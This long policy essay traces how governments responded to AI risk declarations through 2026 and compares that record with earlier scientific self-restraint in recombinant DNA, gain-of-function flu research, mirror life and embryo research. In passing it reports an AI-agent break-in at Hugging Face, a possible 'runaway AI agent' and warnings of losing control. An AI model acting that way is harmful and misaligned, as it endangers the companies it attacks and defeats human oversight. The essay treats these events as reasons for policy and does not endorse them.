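A doctor can avoid a national ban by working in another country. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an 18-member committee on genome editing in December 2018, soon after the news of the twins. In 2021 the committee published common ethical principles and recommendations for governing genome editing across borders, including international registers of research and a confidential way to report experiments that might be illegal or unsafe. An American who had heard about He Jiankui's plans in 2017 could have used such a channel.

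The WHO can advise governments but cannot punish or close a clinic. Its advice has an effect when a government with that power adopts it, as Russia's health ministry did when it cited the WHO's position against Denis Rebrikov's plans. Its recommendations are closer to law than a summit statement, because health ministries belong to the WHO and look to it for guidance, but each ministry decides whether to follow them.

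Five years later, bioethicists were still asking for stronger rules. In October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross of the University of Rochester and Emily Packard Dawson argued in *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, with enforceable rules in place before embryo editing moves from research towards clinical use, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

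Marcy Darnovsky, who co-wrote the 2020 survey and headed the Center for Genetics and Society, thought that a global agreement "could be within reach" because 70 countries already banned the practice outright. Agreement may well be possible, since most governments would only have to promise what their own policies already require. Enforcing the rule would be much harder, because a clinic that edits embryos looks from the outside like any other fertility clinic. Inspectors would need access to its laboratory and records, and the countries most attractive to such a clinic would have to let them in.

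## What governments did after the AI declarations

Many national bans on heritable genome editing are older than the first summit statement, but no country had passed a law written for frontier AI when researchers called for a pause in March 2023. Political leaders have since repeated the researchers' warnings many times, and governments have founded institutions to study the danger. Only a few legislatures have imposed duties backed by fines, and none of the laws discussed here limits the capability of the models a company may train.

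### Leaders who repeated the warning

The extinction statement of May 2023 is one sentence long, which makes it easy to quote in full. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, paraphrased it in June, telling reporters that scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted all of it before the European Parliament in September, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, did the same in a speech in London in October.

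By 2026 such warnings were routine. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN general debate that September, up from five in 2022 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The same week, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to warnings from "leading scientists and executives" but does not name a declaration.

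Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, the first name on that list, was evidently reacting to people inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had warned on social media about the speed of development. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said the following week that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was also in close contact with colleagues abroad. This is good evidence that a researcher's warning can influence a head of government, but Hubinger was speaking for himself, and the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier had made his warning easier to believe.

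### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The extinction statement probably made it easier to justify the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement appeared, and the statement is often credited with bringing it about. But it cannot have first drawn his attention to the subject. His government had already promised £100 million in April for a taskforce on the most capable models, and on 24 May he had discussed existential threats with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

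The link to Britain's AI Safety Institute is better documented, because Sunak quoted the statement in the speech announcing the institute, but the institute grew out of the April taskforce. The United States announced its own institute during the summit. The 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, then agreed on a declaration that mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. It does not mention extinction or cite the researchers' statement.

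Neither institute received the power to stop an AI model's release, and both depended largely on developers' willingness to give them access. Both were renamed in 2025, Britain's as the AI Security Institute and the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Scientists have also gained a formal place at the UN. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, co-chairs its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The panel can warn governments through an official channel but cannot require them to act.

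### Laws with penalties

California, New York and the European Union have gone further. The table lists the main duties, including those in a California bill that never became law. "Operations" means the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| Law | What it requires | Largest fine | Does it forbid building a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Safety protocol, outside audits and a means of full shutdown for models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for a repeat, if the breach caused harm or an imminent threat | No, but it would have forbidden use or release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
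| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, reports on new models and on serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act; takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | No |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices; in force since February 2025 | No sale or use of AI for social scoring, harmful manipulation and certain other purposes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No, it forbids uses |
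| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | For the most capable models: testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports and security | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No, but the Commission can order a model off the market |

SB 1047 had the closest ties to the people behind the declarations. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The bill's findings warn of weapons of mass destruction but don't mention any declaration.

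Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of a threshold based on computation, but it is as much a reason to cover more models as to cover none.

SB 1047 would have applied to all of the largest developers, so their reactions to it can be compared. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, although Altman and Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement the year before. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A leader's signature on the extinction statement was therefore a poor guide to whether the company would accept a legal limit.

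After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. The findings in SB 53 refer to the group's recommendations, so the researchers legislators cited were appointed advisers, not signatories of an open letter. The law is mainly about disclosure. Developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they decide what it contains.

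New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, also with support from Hinton and Bengio. It would have barred developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

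In both states, the duties that survived are ones the leading companies had largely taken on already. Most of them had published safety frameworks before either law existed. But a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine, and one that scraps the framework altogether breaks the law. Both states dropped the ban on releasing a dangerous model, the provision that might have forced a company to give up a product.

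SB 53's fines are also small. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. By comparison, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, or 3% of turnover, under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

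California may be able to do more through the courts. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit at least shows that one government is willing to seek penalties against an AI company. But the state sued after an attack on a real company, when the problem was obvious without a declaration.

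### How much of the European law came from the warnings

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the pause letter, so the letter could not have prompted the Act or most of the practices it prohibits. The letter may have affected the rules for general-purpose models. In April 2023, less than a month after it appeared, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply. They found some of the letter alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules designed for the large models that other products are built on.

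That reply meets the tests of timing and citation better than anything in the American laws. But the EU's member governments had already added general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022, and ChatGPT, released a few days before, was by then drawing legislators' attention in Brussels. The letter probably strengthened rules that members of the Parliament were already considering. The researchers' worries also appear in the final text, where a recital on serious risks includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

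In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but left the duties for the most capable models in place.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president's order cannot repeal them.

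Congress then tried to combine pre-emption with federal duties. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

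The Senate draft would therefore give a federal agency the power that California and New York gave up. If Congress removed that power during negotiations but kept the pre-emption, developers could have fewer duties than they do now. By December neither draft had become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard is possible.

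### The red lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers also suggested steps towards one.

| What the organisers suggested | What had happened by 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| February, Delhi: countries endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI summit | The organisers held a workshop there but report no endorsement |
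| UN scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | The panel published briefs on misaligned AI agents and on helping countries build expertise |
| July, Geneva: the UN dialogue on AI sums up a set of clear red lines | Guterres proposed a pledge to protect children; the next dialogue is in May 2027 |
| By the end of December: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by ministers launching them | The September call asked UN members to "explore" an international institution; a summit in Barbados called for discussions |

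The last step is much easier than meeting the Global Call's main demand, since governments could launch negotiations in December and still be years from an agreement. It is not clear that governments have taken that step.

Under the pledge that Guterres proposed in Geneva, no company would allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. That commitment comes close to a red line, and the Global Call had listed such images among its examples. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, went further and asked governments to agree on red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

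The main obstacle became clear later that month, when Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of frontier AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the leaders' call for testing when it appeared (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

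The United States was willing to deal with China directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

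On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the summit closed with an appeal to governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, covering shared safety measures, common testing and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to finish the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, well before that deadline.

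Two proposals from the summit would let governments withhold market access or purchases from AI developers that refuse their terms. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed, before selling in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the right to cut off a model in an emergency to be a condition of buying it. A large market such as the EU could probably insist on terms like these, but Barbados could not do so alone because a developer would lose very little by leaving.

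Britain now wants another agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a better place to reach the main developers than a coalition without those countries. But Burnham will need the agreement of a president who has just rejected global control. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he wanted international principles before a British AI law, so the G20 negotiation may delay a law that would be easier to agree.

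All these plans run into 2027 or later. The Global Call's deadline is just over three weeks away and will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have done more about autonomous weapons, the subject of the 2015 open letter, but slowly. The process began before the letter, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They first met to do so in May 2014.

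The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a rule that nearly all the others want. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further talks on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, but its resolutions do not bind anyone. Guterres had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026.

Supporters tried again before the convention's review conference in November 2026. At a forum in New York that September, ministers and UN officials urged countries to start negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, which had published the 2015 letter, co-sponsored the forum with six governments and the Red Cross. Its long campaign may have influenced governments more than the letter alone, since diplomats can ignore an old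 list of signatures more easily than an organisation that keeps raising the issue.

On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and the countries left open whether it will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. On 24 November Guterres was still calling for negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

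If the experts keep to their schedule, they will finish more than 13 years after the letter, which warned that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Governments that have since built or bought them have more to give up than they did in 2015.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The strictest proposal now before American legislators comes from Amodei, the head of an AI company. The second part of his *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, calls for a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

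No law passed so far includes a power to block training. The waiting period is also new, and it targets the automated AI research that the company employees warned about in July. Røise (2026) reported in *Ber amerikanske myndigheter bremse utviklingen* that by 1 December Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking the American authorities to slow development.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, because resident evaluators would burden a new rival more than they would Anthropic, and companies that help write a rule tend to write one they already follow. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required little that the company was not already doing.

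The waiting period fits the charge less well. It would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model, and its rivals could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for it. Legislators could also exempt small developers, as California did for most of SB 53. But if the rule let a company's own staff decide when a model counted as "much stronger", it would barely constrain that company.

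### The case against binding limits

Sacks's objection is about who benefits, but others think binding limits would be harmful even if nobody had a selfish reason for proposing them. One argument is that such limits could hold back innovation, because legislators may choose the wrong measure of danger, as Newsom thought they had in SB 1047, and a law is hard to correct once companies have organised themselves around it. Another argument is about power. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and that science-fiction imagery and fear should not drive decisions.

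Even Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents did. Reporting rules like this risk little if they turn out to be mistaken, because a legislature can repeal them without any research having been lost. SB 53 has been in force since January, and developers have continued to release models. The innovation argument is stronger against a power to block training, because a wrong decision could delay a useful discovery.

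The other argument is that an American law would bind only American developers, so Chinese companies that carried on would develop the same dangerous abilities anyway, and the United States would lose its lead. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

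How much a limit on AI would reduce the United States' lead over China depends on the limit. Publishing a framework, as SB 53 requires, takes almost no time away from research, so the law cannot have reduced the lead much. A wait of 60 to 90 days might, if the lead is only a few months. Supporters of limits reply that China's position could change. Chinese scientists helped to write the Beijing red lines in 2024, and their government has now agreed to talk to the United States about incidents. This makes a shared limit conceivable, but neither government has yet offered to accept one.

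Amodei proposed starting with agreements narrow enough for every country to support, and gave the Security Council the example of a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Accepting this ban would be a small concession, since nearly all governments have already joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and forbids developing such weapons. Letting foreign inspectors check what their most capable models can do would be a much larger concession.

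## How some scientists' agreements became enforceable rules

Governments have enforced limits that biologists first set for themselves, though none yet inspects the most capable AI models under a rule that researchers proposed. The best-documented case of such enforcement began in the 1970s, when molecular biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In about two years, they went from a voluntary halt to rules under which a laboratory could lose its grants.

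### The voluntary halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). More than forty years later, Berg signed both the 2015 summit statement on genome editing and the 2019 call for a moratorium.

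By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers or found a way to contain them:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have;
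- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself.

The committee also asked NIH to appoint advisers to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Anyone who stopped work therefore knew roughly when the question would come up again and who would deal with it. The 2015 summit committee did not tell geneticists either of these things.

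Cook-Deegan, who wrote the history *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a US bioethics commission, knew of no violation during the voluntary halt. At least some scientists gave up work they wanted to do. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum endorsing the letter's aims and promising to stop experiments he was "currently engaged in". But the halt lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people most at risk from an accident were the scientists themselves.

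### Four levels of containment

About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, where AI researchers would agree on their principles in 2017. They had to decide whether to end the halt and on what terms. James Watson, who had helped start the halt, now wanted to end it without adopting the strict categories that one working group had proposed.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained that courts might hold scientists liable for injuries and that the government's workplace regulators might claim authority over laboratories. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

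*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matches each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment.

| Level | Experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New types of organism that are unlikely to spread differently or cause worse disease | Restricted access, no sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
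| Moderate | Organisms that might cause significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists thought a few experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level of containment. These included cloning DNA from the most dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

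Weakened bacteria made the agreement much easier to accept. Instead of abandoning an experiment, a scientist could make it safer by using a strain that could not survive outside the laboratory. An inspector could also check most of the safeguards by visiting the laboratory. No such visit could have confirmed that there was "broad societal consensus" or that AI systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

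### How the threat of losing grants worked

Within a day of the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to file an agreement covering each project, and their biosafety committees had to approve most experiments in advance. By 1980 the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that NIH supported, even if the research was privately funded.

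Cook-Deegan describes three cases that tested the rules. The first, at the University of California, San Francisco, began as a misunderstanding. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, cloned the rat insulin gene using a ring of carrier DNA that the NIH committee had provisionally approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. By the time he confirmed that the experiment had worked, he had known about the problem for almost a month. After his laboratory chief spoke to a senior NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a carrier that was certified but less safe.

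The laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, and the journal *Science* exposed it in September. Investigators took no further action, but Ullrich had lost several weeks in a race with other laboratories. The episode came up again almost two decades later in a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly.

Charles Thomas, a prominent scientist at Harvard, had called the dangers "imaginary", although he had helped to write the guidelines. In 1977 an environmental group asked for his records and found that NIH had no agreement on file for his experiments. NIH froze his funding for recombinant DNA work for five months because of the missing agreement. Investigators then concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout.

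Martin Cline, the Los Angeles doctor who tried an early form of gene therapy in 1980, broke the rules deliberately. The federal health department's appeals board reviewed his case in DAB (1982). Cline had asked his university's ethics committee for permission to treat patients with sickle cell disease and waited a year without an answer. He then treated two patients with a related blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, and learned on his return that the committee had refused. Some later accounts place the refusal before the experiments.

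The Israeli reviewers had asked whether his plan fell under the NIH guidelines. The plan he had shown them contained no recombinant DNA, but he used recombinant DNA anyway because he thought it made success more likely. He told the Israeli doctors that he had done so by telephone after he got home.

NIH withheld $162,283 that Cline had expected for the later years of a grant. It also required advance approval for his future experiments on people and with recombinant DNA, and sent its report on the case to the reviewers of his later applications. NIH could punish him for experiments abroad because his university had sponsored them and the agency had paid for some of the early work. Cline argued that the university committee had been slow and lacked expertise, but the appeals board upheld the penalty. He resigned as head of his department.

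### Companies and the relaxation of the rules

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, but Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded scientists followed them voluntarily. One reason was that a scandal might have led to stricter regulation. Spivak and colleagues count 14 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress between the publication of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Some would have required licences, with fines or prison for violations. None became law, but Maryland and New York passed their own laws, and six towns and cities, including Berkeley and Princeton, set local rules.

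The companies did not have to follow the strictest version of the rules for long. In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978 and amended them five times in two years. By then researchers had used the technique to make human insulin, so scientists and companies also had more to gain from looser rules.

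Relaxing the guidelines was consistent with the original agreement. Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that protection should be greatest at the start and change as people learned more about the risks. Cook-Deegan suspects that more scientists would have broken the guidelines if they had been more burdensome or harder to justify scientifically. If he is right, NIH kept scientists' cooperation partly by dropping restrictions that the evidence no longer supported.

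### Was Asilomar too narrow?

The organisers chose participants for their scientific expertise and confined the agenda to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent the conference an open letter asking that the halt continue until the public had a larger role. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists had been making public policy "in private", though 16 journalists had attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended.

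Critics also suspect, with good evidence, that the scientists wanted to protect themselves from legislation. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, warned the meeting that its recommendations might turn into law, and the lawyers' warnings helped to produce the agreement. But scientists who want to avoid legislation can still propose sensible safety rules, and these rules were strict enough to annoy many of the people who had to follow them.

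The organisers' best defence for limiting the discussion to safety is that experiments could settle the question. Scientists could test whether a bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and the answer changed people's minds. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with American limits on fetal and embryo research, which rest on moral disagreements that no experiment can resolve. Congress restricted that research in 1985, lifted the restriction in 1993 and introduced a new one soon afterwards. If the Asilomar participants had tried to agree on the ethics of altering people, they might not have produced any safety rules.

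NIH's committee later took up some of the questions that Asilomar had left out. After the Cline case, it began to review proposals for gene therapy, with help from lawyers and ethicists, and it had considered 149 by the end of 1996. Asilomar's failure to discuss weapons is harder to excuse. Soviet scientists attended, and one of them told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Their government was then building a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the programme, but it might have made the other participants less confident that accidents were the main danger.

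The defence does not justify leaving out the public. The question on the agenda was whether bacteria could escape from a laboratory, and people who live near one have an interest in the answer. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, later imposed its own temporary halt. The scientists might have eased the quarrel that followed by inviting some of their neighbours.

### What the influenza pauses stopped

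Influenza researchers agreed to a similar halt, but only after the experiments that caused the alarm were over. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, although scientists who relied on US money then had to wait for new funding rules.

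During the pause, the advisory board changed its mind and both papers appeared in full. The researchers gave up a year of follow-up experiments, a real sacrifice in a competitive field. But their pause did not stop the two experiments that had alarmed people or keep the methods secret.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH exempted ten of them. The government ended the pause in December 2017 without settling whether the research was worth the risk. It introduced a special review for proposals for such research, and officials later approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

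The dispute over making flu viruses more transmissible was harder to settle than the one over recombinant DNA. In the 1970s, further research showed that an ordinary laboratory bacterium was less dangerous than people had feared. Further research is unlikely to show that the fear about flu was unfounded, because a flu virus is dangerous if scientists succeed in making it more transmissible.

President Trump ordered a third pause on 5 May 2025. Funding agencies had to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the White House had 120 days to produce a new policy. It took almost 15 months. The result, published in July 2026, is much broader than the earlier rules, as 王 describes:

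- It appears to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules covered only certain ones.
- It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or escape the immune system.
- An independent committee, and no longer the funding agency, will review doubtful projects.
- Violators can lose their federal money and be unable to get new life sciences grants for up to five years.

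The pause that began in 2025 has stopped research that few people had worried about, while the 2012 pause covered little more than the work that had caused the alarm. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, thought the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

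The new policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. The government wants a law that would cover them, but only Congress can pass one. A separate policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Universities will probably obey both policies because they need federal grants, but people with private money can carry on, as they could under the earlier restriction on stem cell funding.

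### Scientists who gave up on mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them. Such a bacterium might be very hard to stop, because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules and could fail to notice it.

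In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned about this danger in *Science*. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as Common Dreams reported. They also asked funders not to support the work. Unlike the 2015 statement on genome editing, the warning sets no condition about public opinion.

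According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror life had been trying to create it themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. The signatories believed that nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay about the warning, explains that most scientists had assumed mirror organisms would be harmless because they would interact so little with ordinary life. Many researchers in the field signed after discussing the risks in more depth.

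These scientists gave up something they had wanted and publicly explained why. The warning is therefore one of the clearest cases of expert opinion changing what researchers do. Still, they gave up less than Curtiss did in 1974. The essay describes mirror life as a minor, poorly funded field whose goal was decades away, so few careers depended on it. Scientists can also still make mirror-image proteins, which Science Focus reported may be useful as drugs because they seem to last longer in the body.

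Institutions had begun to act on the warning by late 2026:

- Several American funders had said that they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The US government made this a rule for federal money in July.
- The US National Academies had held a workshop on the subject and published an account of it, National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).
- The UN's scientific advisory board had concluded in March that the ability to create mirror life was growing.
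- No government had passed a law against it, according to 王, and scientists disagreed about whether there should be a ban.

The signatories had also planned conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss the risks and possible policies, according to Think Global Health. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. The recombinant DNA rules developed in roughly this order.

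Governments probably have more time to act than they did in 1974. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. But any law will have to specify where acceptable research ends. A ban on mirror bacteria alone would let laboratories develop nearly all the parts, while a ban on the parts could block useful drugs.

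### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The British limit on growing human embryos began as expert advice and became criminal law. In 1984 a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was clear even to people who disagreed about when an embryo deserves protection.

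Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. The Act also set up a regulator that licenses and inspects laboratories. A scientist who breaks the limit can go to prison for up to ten years. Some other countries passed similar laws. In the United States and China, scientists followed the limit as guidance.

For 25 years the 14-day limit barely affected research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days, and both stopped before the limit. The Cambridge scientists would have committed a crime by going past it. No federal law prohibited the New York team, led by Ali Brivanlou, from continuing, but it gave the international guideline as its reason for stopping. The team gave up results it could probably have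 had within days, so guidance alone seems to have restrained it, although its members also had a university and a reputation to consider.

Scientists began to press for a longer limit once the 14-day limit began to hinder their research. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, and instead recommended public discussion and special review of each proposal. Researchers also found a way to study later development without breaking the rule, by building embryo-like structures from stem cells. By 2023 some of these resembled an embryo at about 14 days, and the British limit did not apply to them.

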